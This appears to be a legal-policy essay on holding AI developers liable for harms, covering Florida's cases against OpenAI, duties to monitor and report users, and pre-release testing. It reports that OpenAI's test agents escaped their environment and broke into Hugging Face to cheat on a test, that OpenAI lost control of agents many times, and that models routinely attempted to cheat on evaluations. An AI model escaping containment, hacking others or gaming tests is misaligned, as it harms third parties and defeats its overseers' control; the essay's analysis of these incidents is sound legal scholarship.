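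Prosecutors can also pool only what people know. If no employee has opened the flag on the militia's account, there is no knowledge of it to pool, even though the warning is on the company's computers. A developer that replaced its human reviewers with AI models would leave prosecutors with fewer people whose knowledge they could pool, even if the models were better at identifying murderers.

None of these rules covers the militia's officer. He is the developer's customer rather than its employee, he has broken its terms of use, and he is not killing villagers for its benefit. A deployer is usually a customer too, running its own business for its own profit. To convict the developer over a customer's crime, a prosecutor still has to prove that someone inside the company is guilty.

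### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026 over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A gunman killed two people and wounded six there on 17 April 2025. Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, had allegedly asked ChatGPT about guns, the busiest times at the student union and how many victims would attract national attention. Uthmeier was considering charges against the company itself, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

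Florida's criminal investigation into OpenAI is based on accessory liability. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) explains that anyone in Florida who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

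But ChatGPT is not a person, and Florida's standard jury instructions require an accessory to have consciously intended the crime to happen. Even if a court treated ChatGPT's answers as OpenAI's own words, prosecutors would have to prove that intention. They would need to show that an employee knew what Ikner was planning and meant to help him, and it is very unlikely that any employee did.

The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors are looking for individuals to hold responsible. They asked OpenAI for lists of its executives, managers and ChatGPT employees, and for its policies on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reports that in September Uthmeier was still asking what executives had intended and how aware they had been. Uthmeier also argued that Ikner's questions should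 at least have prompted a warning to the police. That is an accusation of neglect, which is not enough to make someone an accessory.

The state has extended the investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, because the suspect allegedly used ChatGPT too. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) described the investigation as still under way on 8 September. Uthmeier had not announced charges against OpenAI by then.

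### Florida's civil suit and proposed law

The state's civil suit does not depend on finding a guilty employee. Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. (Victims' relatives have brought suits of their own.)

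Florida argues that OpenAI should have known what damage its chatbot would cause (Waagmeester, 2026, *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*). Under the state's trade practices statute, a court can impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. So this standard already applies to AI developers in Florida, but it concerns whether a company should have known that its own conduct was unlawful, not whether it should have known of its users' crimes.

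The claims against Altman resemble command responsibility even more closely. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT and controlled, approved and ratified the company's unlawful conduct. It also accuses him of recklessness and utter disregard for the risk to human life. If this is true, Altman had effective control over OpenAI's staff. He had no such control over Ikner, but the state does not need to prove that he did.

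OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because the complaint referred to a federal statute on children's privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). By mid-September a federal judge had sent it back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

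In the latest reported step in the case, Uthmeier asked the state court on 28 September for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the motion, OpenAI and Altman have publicly endorsed such restraint. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies for the whole industry and not just one company, and it had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

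An injunction is a sensible remedy for a danger nobody intended, because a judge can order a company to change what it does without finding anyone guilty. But this injunction has little to do with the Florida State shooting. The motion relies heavily on incidents in which OpenAI's own agents broke into other people's systems. Halting new models might prevent more break-ins, but it would not change how the existing ChatGPT answers someone who is planning to kill.

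Uthmeier has also proposed a new criminal law that would not require prosecutors to find a guilty employee. It would apply to any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime, including companies with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's business in Florida. *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (Reynolds, 2026) notes that legislators will not consider any bill before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

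Practical control resembles effective control in the law of command responsibility, except that it is control over the product rather than the criminal. Developers clearly have practical control over the models they host. The proposal could also cover a small business that puts someone else's model on its website, because that business distributes the product.

The larger problem, according to The Capitolist, is that Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company must have known or intended. If the new law required neither knowledge nor intent, a company could face suspension because one user out of millions obtained help with a murder, however good its safeguards were. If the law required the company to have intended the crime, it would add little to existing law. A version that required the company to have ignored clear warnings about the user would be fairer and much closer to Article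 28(b) of the Rome Statute.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The position is very different when a developer's own AI agents do the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models with some usual safeguards reduced. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. According to KQED, OpenAI had told them to hack but not to attack another company. Slabe, citing an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own test had caused it.

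OpenAI had almost all the kinds of control over these agents that it lacks over a customer. It had made the models, set the task, reduced the safeguards and chosen the computers they ran on, and it could have ended the test at any time. No customer was involved, so OpenAI could not blame anyone else's misuse.

Yet a criminal charge would probably have failed. The main American hacking statute requires that somebody intentionally gained access to a computer without permission. An OpenAI engineer who had meant the company's agents to do this would be guilty, just as if he had used any other hacking tool, and OpenAI would be guilty through him. But it appears that no employee wanted this to happen at Hugging Face, so no employee committed a crime that a court could attribute to the company. The Florida case does have a suspect who could be guilty, but he is not part of OpenAI.

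California instead brought a civil suit on 16 November 2026, under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

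Article 28(b) covers conscious disregard but not carelessness, so whether the company ignored a sign or missed it would be crucial. That difference matters less in a civil suit about foreseeable danger. The 80 incidents could be strong evidence if many of them happened before July, since a company that has repeatedly lost control of its agents has good reason to expect to lose control again. Incidents after July would show only that the danger continued, which would still help a state seeking an injunction.

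Hugging Face did not sue. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational decision for a smaller company that depends on the industry around it. But the decision shows why a legal system may not want to rely on victims to hold AI companies to account.

### Treating an AI as an employee

One way to fill the gap is to change the rule about whose conduct counts as the company's. Mihailis Diamantis, an American legal scholar, argues that the law is out of date in assuming that a company can act only through human beings. According to Slabe, he wants courts to treat an AI much like an employee and attribute its conduct to the company if the company controls the AI and gains from its work. Courts would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

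This would turn Uthmeier's remark about ChatGPT into a legal rule. It might also cover customer misuse, which *respondeat superior* does not reach unless an employee is guilty. In an American court, a human clerk who knowingly compiled the militia's lists for a fee would make his employer an accessory. On Diamantis's approach, a hosted model that did so might make the company hosting it an accessory too.

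Slabe objects that, under a rule of attribution, a company whose AI broke the law would be just as guilty with excellent safeguards as with none. This is true, but American law already treats companies this way when their human employees break the law, as Hilton's case shows. A prosecutor may still decide not to bring charges, or a judge may impose a smaller fine, because the company took good precautions. The objection therefore applies to *respondeat superior* in general, although it is stronger when a company's AI answers millions of people a day.

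Slabe also doubts that prosecutors could easily prove the pattern of conduct, because investigating AI systems is complex and expensive. But if the developer had kept the version of the model that the militia used, prosecutors would in one respect have better evidence than they do about a person, because experts could give the model the officer's request again with small changes. If it compiled the lists even when the user announced a massacre, that would suggest that a murderous purpose made no difference to its behaviour. Whether this amounts to *knowledge* of the massacre is a harder question, and Diamantis's proposal would need an answer to it before it could support a conviction for helping with murder.

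It can also be hard to say whose employee the AI is. Krook points out that an AI agent acts on behalf of its user, while the developer sets its limits. The militia's officer gives the model its task and gets the lists, so he controls it and benefits from it at least as much as the developer does. With an open-weight model, Diamantis's rule would presumably apply only to whoever runs each copy.

Even in the break-in at Hugging Face, which seems an ideal case for the proposal, it is hard to say whether OpenAI benefited. The company benefits from testing its models, but not obviously from agents that cheated, since this made the test less useful. A company is not usually guilty when an employee commits a crime purely for his own ends, so a court would have to decide whether it was enough that the agents were doing OpenAI's work when they broke in.

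### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe would keep the attribution rules unchanged and punish the company for its own failure to prevent a crime. He takes the idea from Britain, where a company can be guilty of a *failure-to-prevent offence* if someone acting for it commits a crime and the company lacked proper procedures to prevent it. Parliament created the first such offence for bribery in 2010 and added others for helping with tax evasion in 2017. He models his proposal on the newest, section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which covers fraud and came into force in September 2025.

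| Element | Section 199 | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | A large organisation | A company that developed and deployed the AI system, even if only for internal use |
| Who or what does the harm | An employee, agent, subsidiary or other person providing services for the organisation | The AI system |
| What the prosecutor proves | That this person committed fraud, intending to benefit the organisation or its clients | That the system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute |
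| Mental state | The fraudster must have been dishonest; the organisation need not have known | None, for either the system or the company |
| Defence | Reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or good reason to have none | Reasonable precautions and due diligence to prevent such harm |
| Who proves the defence | The organisation, on the balance of probabilities | The company |

The prosecutor must prove the elements of either offence beyond reasonable doubt. The company must then prove its defence because, as Slabe says, it has the evidence about its own precautions. He describes his proposal as in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. A company that should have taken a precaution and did not would be guilty whether the fault lay with one executive or in fifty people's separate decisions, so nobody would have to pick one person to take the blame for the others.

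Slabe's proposed offence would allow a criminal court to judge OpenAI's precautions at Hugging Face without attributing guilty minds to the agents. Its scope would depend on the threshold of harm, which Slabe does not specify. He says the damage in July was contained, so the offence might not cover the incident that prompted his proposal if legislators set the threshold at deaths or many millions of dollars in damage. If they set it low enough to cover near misses, prosecutors could investigate a company for minor software faults.

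Krook goes further and supports strict liability offences for developers whose systems harm the public. Slabe rejects this for serious crimes. He argues that American courts have largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses and might deter useful work. These are good reasons, but they also apply to the offence he proposes if its defence is too hard to prove.

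Juries do not always accept that a company's precautions were adequate. In 2018 an English jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small building firm, of failing to prevent bribery, although the firm had itself reported the bribes to the authorities. So Slabe seems too optimistic when he says a responsible AI company would have little to worry about.

### Whether the offence would cover customers

Section 199 itself would not make a developer guilty of the militia's crimes, or even of a customer's fraud. A customer does not provide services for the developer, and he commits fraud to enrich himself.

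Slabe's offence looks broader because he puts the AI system in the place of the employee. A court would not have to treat the militia's officer as acting for the developer, since the model made the lists and the developer deployed the model. It would be harder to establish that the model caused the killings. Criminal courts are usually reluctant to hold that one person caused what another freely chose to do. In 2007, the House of Lords held that a man who supplied another with a syringe of heroin had not caused the other man's death, because the other man chose to inject it.

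The proposal is unclear about whether the offence covers misuse by customers. Slabe's main statement of the offence refers only to harm that the AI system caused. But the defence refers to precautions against the system "causing or materially assisting or encouraging" harm, and he later says that the prosecutor may prove that the system materially contributed to it. If material contribution is enough, the offence would probably cover the militia's lists and might cover the Florida State shooting. Legislators who want to include customer misuse should say so in the definition of the offence.

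Legislators should hesitate before enacting Slabe's offence. Section 199 makes a company liable for fraud by someone who works for it and means to benefit it or its clients, and that relationship is a good reason to hold the company responsible. A customer who commits murder doesn't work for the developer, which gains only his subscription fee. With 100 million users, some are bound to commit serious crimes with a model's help, and prosecutors could prove the elements of the offence in many of those cases. The company would then have to prove, after a massacre and with grieving families in court, that its precautions had been reasonable. In Bemba's case the prosecutors had to identify the measures he should have taken, but under Slabe's offence the company would have to show that no such measure was missing.

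Reversing the burden of proof would be fairer if it applied only when the developer's own agents cause the harm, as at Hugging Face, because in that case the company chose the task and has nearly all the evidence. If a customer causes the harm, the prosecutor could reasonably be required to prove that the company had specific information about that customer or lacked a particular safeguard that the law required. An open-weight developer would rarely have such information, so only a rule about safeguards before release would affect it much.

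American banking law is a better model for customer misuse than section 199. Slabe mentions that Congress has made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and that TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about this failure. Three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. A prosecutor does not have to show that the launderers worked for the bank or that a better programme would have stopped them, because the crime is failing to maintain the programme. Congress could create a similar offence for a developer that wilfully left alarming flags unread, but it would first have to require developers to monitor their users.

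## What a duty to monitor use and report users would require

Before a law could punish a developer for leaving alarming flags unread, it would have to specify how the developer should find and respond to them. For a hosted model, the law might require the developer to scan conversations with software, have people read the ones it flags, and look for other accounts belonging to users it bans. It might also require a written threshold for reporting users to the police, and a named person who decides whether each case meets it and records the reasons. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that run on other people's computers.

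### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI already takes several of these steps with ChatGPT, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems search for signs of violence in what users write and how they behave. Trained reviewers read each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. Banned users can appeal, but OpenAI may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

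OpenAI has relaxed its threshold for telling the police about users. In August 2025, it said it "may" refer a case to them if its reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). It did not refer users who threatened only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. In June 2025, it had banned the account of the person who would kill eight people in the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, but it had not told the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

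After the shooting, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had made its reporting criteria more flexible several months before. Staff now considered that someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. By April, OpenAI said that it notifies the police, rather than that it may notify them, when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk.

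If OpenAI relaxed its criteria several months before O'Leary's letter of 26 February, it probably did so before the shooting. It could then have applied the new criteria to the people it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary does not mention any such review. If there was none, a court deciding what OpenAI should have known might ask why, since rereading old cases takes less work than scanning every new conversation.

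Imminence is an awkward test for a developer to apply. The Tumbler Ridge killer waited eight months before attacking. A reviewer can see what a user has typed, but only the police can easily find out whether he owns a gun or has threatened his neighbours. A threshold based on whether the threat is serious and plausible would suit a reviewer better than one based on when the user will act.

Linking accounts is also difficult. O'Leary says that OpenAI had a system for finding people who return after a ban, but that it did not find the killer's second account until her name became public. If OpenAI needed her name to link the accounts, a strict duty to find returning users might force developers to check everyone's identity, which would end anonymous use.

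The dispute over Tumbler Ridge illustrates why a developer should name the person who decides whether to report a user. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's public relations team overruled investigators who wanted to alert the police, and that Sam Altman ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part and says that the investigators report to him. A signed note of the decision, written at the time, would settle much of the dispute.

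The record should include both sides of the conversation. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, police arrested a Brazilian farmer over an alleged plan to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show whether the farmer was serious and whether the chatbot encouraged him.

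### Which steps the law would demand

The table compares these steps with the main tests of knowledge. It again assumes that the user counts as a subordinate where command responsibility requires one. "Actual knowledge" here refers to the law on accessories, and "should have known" includes ordinary negligence.

| Step | Actual knowledge | Consciously disregarded | Had reason to know | Should have known |
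|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan conversations | No | No | No | Yes, if a reasonable developer would |
| Read the flags | No | Only if someone already knows that a flag clearly indicates a crime | Yes, if a flag is alarming enough to justify inquiry | Yes |
| Look for a banned user's other accounts | No, but the developer must not knowingly help him again | Only if there are clear signs that he is still planning a crime | Yes, if there is good reason to expect him back | Yes, with reasonable effort |
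| Tell the police | No, unless another law requires it | Yes, if it is a necessary and reasonable measure | Yes, if it is a necessary and reasonable measure | Yes for a military commander; disputed in negligence |
| Set a threshold, name a decision-maker and record reasons | No | No | No | Not in themselves, though their absence may be evidence of carelessness |

Only the "should have known" test would require a developer to start monitoring use. Under the other tests, a developer that scans nothing receives no flags and has little to respond to. None of them strictly requires the paperwork either, so legislators who want it would have to require it explicitly. Whether negligence law obliges a developer to tell the police about a dangerous user is disputed, and OpenAI denies in the suit over the Florida State shooting that it had any duty to give a warning.

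### What companies disclose

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police or other authorities between July and September 2026. As Rijo points out, it did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they concerned or how many it had made in earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including that information.

Some referrals have been useful. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend and listed the places she often visited. OpenAI alerted the FBI. The man later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, though his lawyer said he had never owned the guns he boasted of.

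Anthropic publishes more about bans than about referrals. It reports closing 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic 2026). In the second half, 52,000 users appealed and 1,700 of them (about 3 per cent) succeeded. This success rate is weak evidence of how many bans were mistaken, because fewer than 4 per cent of banned users appealed. The 1.45 million total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

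The public knows about Anthropic's police referrals mostly from news reports. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses two. On a Friday in August 2026, a user told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. In October, a woman in Florida told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company reported her. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home. She told them she used Claude as a diary.

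Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies do not explain who decides whether to report a user, how quickly, or by what threshold, though he does not argue that the company should have kept quiet. His complaint is fair. If the man in San Francisco had been serious, he would have had the whole weekend and Monday to act, and without a published standard nobody outside the company can judge whether it responded too slowly.

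The companies also publish reports on organised misuse. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. Google's threat analysts have described state-backed hackers' use of its Gemini models, and their 2025 reports mention disabling accounts but give no total. Success against scammers is weak evidence that a developer would find a lone killer, because investigators can often recognise a network by the similar behaviour of its accounts, and one person acting alone leaves no such pattern.

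### When one flag in a thousand is right

Because so few users plan violence, even a good filter's flags will mostly be wrong, and the results will depend heavily on the people who review them. Suppose that a developer has one billion users, of whom 1,000 plan violence in a given year. Its filter catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Reviewers read every flag and pass 90 per cent of the people planning violence and 1 per cent of the others to investigators. Of the people they receive, the investigators refer 90 per cent of those planning violence and 10 per cent of the others to the police. These numbers are invented, but they are not especially pessimistic.

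| Stage | People planning violence | Other people | Share who are planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | One in a million |
| Flagged by the filter | 990 | About 1,000,000 | About one in 1,000 |
| Passed on by reviewers | 891 | About 10,000 | About one in 12 |
| Referred by investigators | 802 | About 1,000 | About 45 per cent |

A filter that caught all 1,000 planners would hardly help, since it would find only ten more and still flag a million other people. Cutting the rate of false flags would help much more. If that rate were 0.01 per cent, about one flag in 100 would be right.

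Human review greatly improves the odds that a flagged user is a planner, but reviewers and investigators together dismiss 188 planners whom the filter had caught. Investigators also misjudge a larger share of the innocent people they see than reviewers do, because they see only the ones who sounded most dangerous, such as someone whose dark joke a reviewer took seriously.

Suppose instead that the developer skipped review and reported every flag. The police would receive about 2,700 reports a day, nearly all about harmless people such as novelists, worried parents and angry teenagers. If each report took five hours to check, the police would need about 2,800 full-time officers to check them all. They would probably start to ignore the reports, including the 990 that were correct. Armed police would go to the homes of some of the million innocent users, and others might lose a job or a visa.

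Reporting after the first review would be more defensible. The police would then receive about 30 reports a day, two or three of them correct. It may be worthwhile to check on eleven innocent people to find one person who is planning a mass shooting, but not to find one person who is threatening to slap someone. The threshold for reporting should therefore depend on how much harm the user seems to be planning and how likely he is to do it.

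Review may also be affordable. At ten minutes a flag, the developer would need about 93 full-time reviewers. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total would be less than 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer that earned $20 billion. The developer would struggle to convince a court that this expense was unreasonable. But the example assumes that the filter makes one judgment about each user per year. If it instead judged each conversation and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, and each user had 100 conversations a year, the developer would face 100 million false flags and need more than 9,000 reviewers. It would have to flag fewer conversations, and so would miss more killers.

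Real review teams may be much smaller than this. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read. Under a "should have known" standard, a backlog would be a poor excuse if the company could easily have hired more people.

### Privacy and users who leave

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and thoughts they are ashamed of. The Canadian law professor Geist (2026) objects that identifying dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing these private exchanges. He notes that a 2021 Canadian proposal to make platforms monitor users and report them to the police drew widespread criticism.

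One reply is that the developer's computers already have to process every message to answer it, so an automated scan adds little intrusion if nobody sees the result. The more serious intrusion comes when an employee reads a conversation, which in the example would happen to about one user in a thousand each year. The developer could reduce the harm by showing reviewers only what they need, deleting the flags they dismiss and telling users in advance about the monitoring.

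This reply is partly right, but it assumes that the system will look only for murderers. Once a developer can search every conversation for signs of crime, a government may ask it to search for other things. In a country that treats organising a protest as a crime, a duty to report planned crimes would require the developer to inform on people planning protests. Legislators should therefore limit the duty to threats of death or serious injury, and courts elsewhere should be wary of demands that go further.

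Geist (2026), *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, favors more openness about what companies do over more reporting to the police. It discusses OpenAI's standard of "imminent and credible risk", which was why the company did not call the police about Tumbler Ridge. Users ought to know when a company may disclose their private conversations. Publishing a threshold might help a few careful criminals stay below it, but a general description would reveal little.

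Monitoring may also drive people to models that nobody monitors. The militia's officer could download an open-weight model, and would have good reason to if he had heard about other users' arrests. But many dangerous people are less careful. The Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed his plans for two months, and the woman in Florida wrote her threats to a company even though she could easily have looked up on her phone that it monitored users. Monitoring is likely to work better against people who are impulsive, lonely or unwell than against organised groups.

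We should worry most about losing users who have violent thoughts and want help with them. If they expect a visit from the police, they may stop talking to the chatbot and not talk to anyone else. A developer can reduce this problem by treating users who want to be talked out of violence very differently from those who ask for help planning it.

### The incentive not to look

Under American law, an online service's duty to report child sexual abuse material depends on actual knowledge. A service that knows of apparent material on its systems must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The largest services face fines of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report. But the statute does not require services to monitor their users or search for the material.

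A company can therefore avoid most of the duty by not searching. In 2023 Facebook made about 17.8 million reports to NCMEC, while Apple made 267. It is implausible that Apple's customers had almost none of this material. Apple had planned to check photos users uploaded to its storage service, but abandoned the idea after critics attacked it as surveillance.

Anthropic's figures follow the same pattern, with 613 pieces of content reported in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. In the first period it described using a technique that recognises copies of known images, and by the second it had added software that can detect new ones. Growth in the number of users may explain some of the increase, but better detection probably explains much of it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, although OpenAI notes that several reports may concern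 the same user or image.

Congress had some reason not to require searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but courts have generally allowed evidence from scans that companies choose to run. If the law required the scans, a defendant could argue that the company had searched his messages on the government's behalf without a warrant, and a court might exclude the evidence. Defendants could raise the same objection to a duty to scan conversations with chatbots.

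Possessing a child abuse image is itself a crime, whatever the user means to do next, and software can recognise a known copy with few mistakes. A conversation about murder, by contrast, is only evidence of what might happen. A developer could read all of it and still honestly deny *knowing* that the user was planning to kill anyone. A duty that began only with actual knowledge would therefore be even less effective against violence than it is against child abuse, and would give developers the same reason not to look.

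The "should have known" standard removes most of that advantage. If a reasonable developer would have scanned for requests like the militia's, a developer that chose not to scan would be liable for what the scan would have found. It could still avoid the duty by releasing the model's weights, unless a separate rule governed release.

The opposite danger is that developers would report too much. A developer that fails to report a user who later kills someone may face ruinous lawsuits, whereas a needless report burdens mainly the user and the police. Banks have a similar incentive. American financial institutions must report certain transactions that they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" involve crime, and in 2023 they filed about 4.6 million reports. They probably filed many of these to protect themselves from liability.

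Legislators could reduce both incentives by judging the developer's system as a whole. A developer that ran a reasonable system would not be liable if its reviewers honestly misjudged a user who went on to kill someone, but it could be liable if it reported people carelessly. Victims of a mistake would find this less satisfying, but reviewers would be freer to dismiss flags they think are wrong.

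### European and Canadian rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online intermediaries, such as social networks and other services that store what users post. Article 8 forbids authorities to impose a general duty on them to monitor users' information or look actively for illegal activity. Companies may still monitor voluntarily. They might avoid doing so for fear of losing their protection from liability, but under Article 7 they do not lose it merely because they investigate in good faith.

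An intermediary that stores users' information can lose its protection against damages if it is aware of facts that make illegal activity apparent. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a case under an earlier version of this rule, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a diligent business aware of those facts should have recognised the illegality. Under European law, then, liability can depend on what a company should have concluded from information it had, which is close to the tribunals' "reason to know". A broader "should have known" standard could conflict with Article 8, because blaming a company for not scanning all its users would in effect require it to do so.

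Article 18 is stricter once a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The service must then promptly tell the authorities. The crime need only be likely, not imminent, which is a lower threshold than the one OpenAI has set for itself. A reviewer who understood what the militia's officer was preparing would almost certainly have to report him.

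It is less clear that these rules apply to an ordinary chatbot conversation, in which the company's own model writes half the text. OpenAI publishes its *Transparency Report 2025* under the Act, while Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the services within the Act's scope. If the rules apply, a government could not make developers scan every conversation. It could probably still order a developer to look for a particular banned user, since the Act permits monitoring in specific cases.

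Canada's government proposed another approach in June 2026, four months after Tumbler Ridge. Its Bill C-34 would require chatbot services to be open about their thresholds for reporting users in a crisis (Government of Canada, 2026). GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* adds that a new commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, and that companies could defend themselves by proving due diligence. Fines could reach 5 per cent of worldwide revenue or 20 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater.

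Critics of Bill C-34 focus on section 51. According to Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, it would require chatbot services to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and they could not do this without monitoring everything. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* says that nothing in the bill requires companies to search proactively for harmful content. Both could be right, because a developer could train the model to stop such a conversation by itself, without keeping a log or alerting an employee. This would intrude much less on users' privacy, but nobody would warn the intended victim.

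## What a duty to test models and correct them would require

Tests before release can show a developer what users will be able to do with a model, while monitoring provides no information until people use it. Tests also help a court decide what the developer should have known. If the developer ran a test, the records show what the developer learned. If not, a court can ask whether a reasonable developer would have run the test and what the test would probably have shown.

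### Tests before release

A dangerous-capability test measures how well a model can help with something harmful, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a computer. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards first to find out the most it can do. In red-teaming, people usually leave the safeguards on and try to get past them, as a criminal would. Developers often hire outsiders to do the red-teaming, since employees may be reluctant to find a fault that would delay a launch.

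To test whether the model could produce lists like the militia's, the developer could give it invented voter rolls and phone records and check how accurately it listed an ethnic group's members by village. Red-teamers could then ask for the same lists while pretending to work for an aid agency. Each test could be done in a few days, so the time required would be a poor excuse for skipping it. The developer would have a better excuse if nobody had thought of this danger. A general-purpose model can help with thousands of kinds of harm, and after a massacre, the kind that occurred will seem obvious. A court should therefore ask whether published research, other developers' tests or complaints about earlier models would have suggested the danger beforehand.

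Test results can also mislead. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Some tests are dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a capability test, so a duty to test would have to include a duty to contain the test.

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds in advance. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or delay the release. It reports the test results in a system card, which it publishes with the model. Thresholds matter in court because a score that crosses one is a warning to the developer. An executive whose company had written that a score of 50 per cent was dangerous could not plausibly say that a score of 60 per cent meant nothing to him.

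Recorded test results can leave open how dangerous a model is, as Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. In one trial, people who used the model for a creative biology task did about twice as well as people without it, but experts did not think any of their plans was likely to succeed. The model also did so well on most of the automated biology tests that those tests could no longer rule out a higher level of danger. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not reached the company's next threshold for biological weapons, and released it.

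If someone later made a weapon with the model's help, the victims' lawyers would cite the doubled performance, and Anthropic would cite the experts. The card would show that Anthropic knew of this general kind of risk, which is useful evidence of negligence. It would not show that Anthropic knew its safeguards would fail, or how far a skilled team could get with the model in six months. These biology results would also provide no evidence about a militia looking for people's homes.

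### A developer's framework as evidence

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in America, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not just by what is common. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. A developer therefore cannot excuse itself by showing that its competitors skipped the same cheap test, and its position would be worse if they had all run it.

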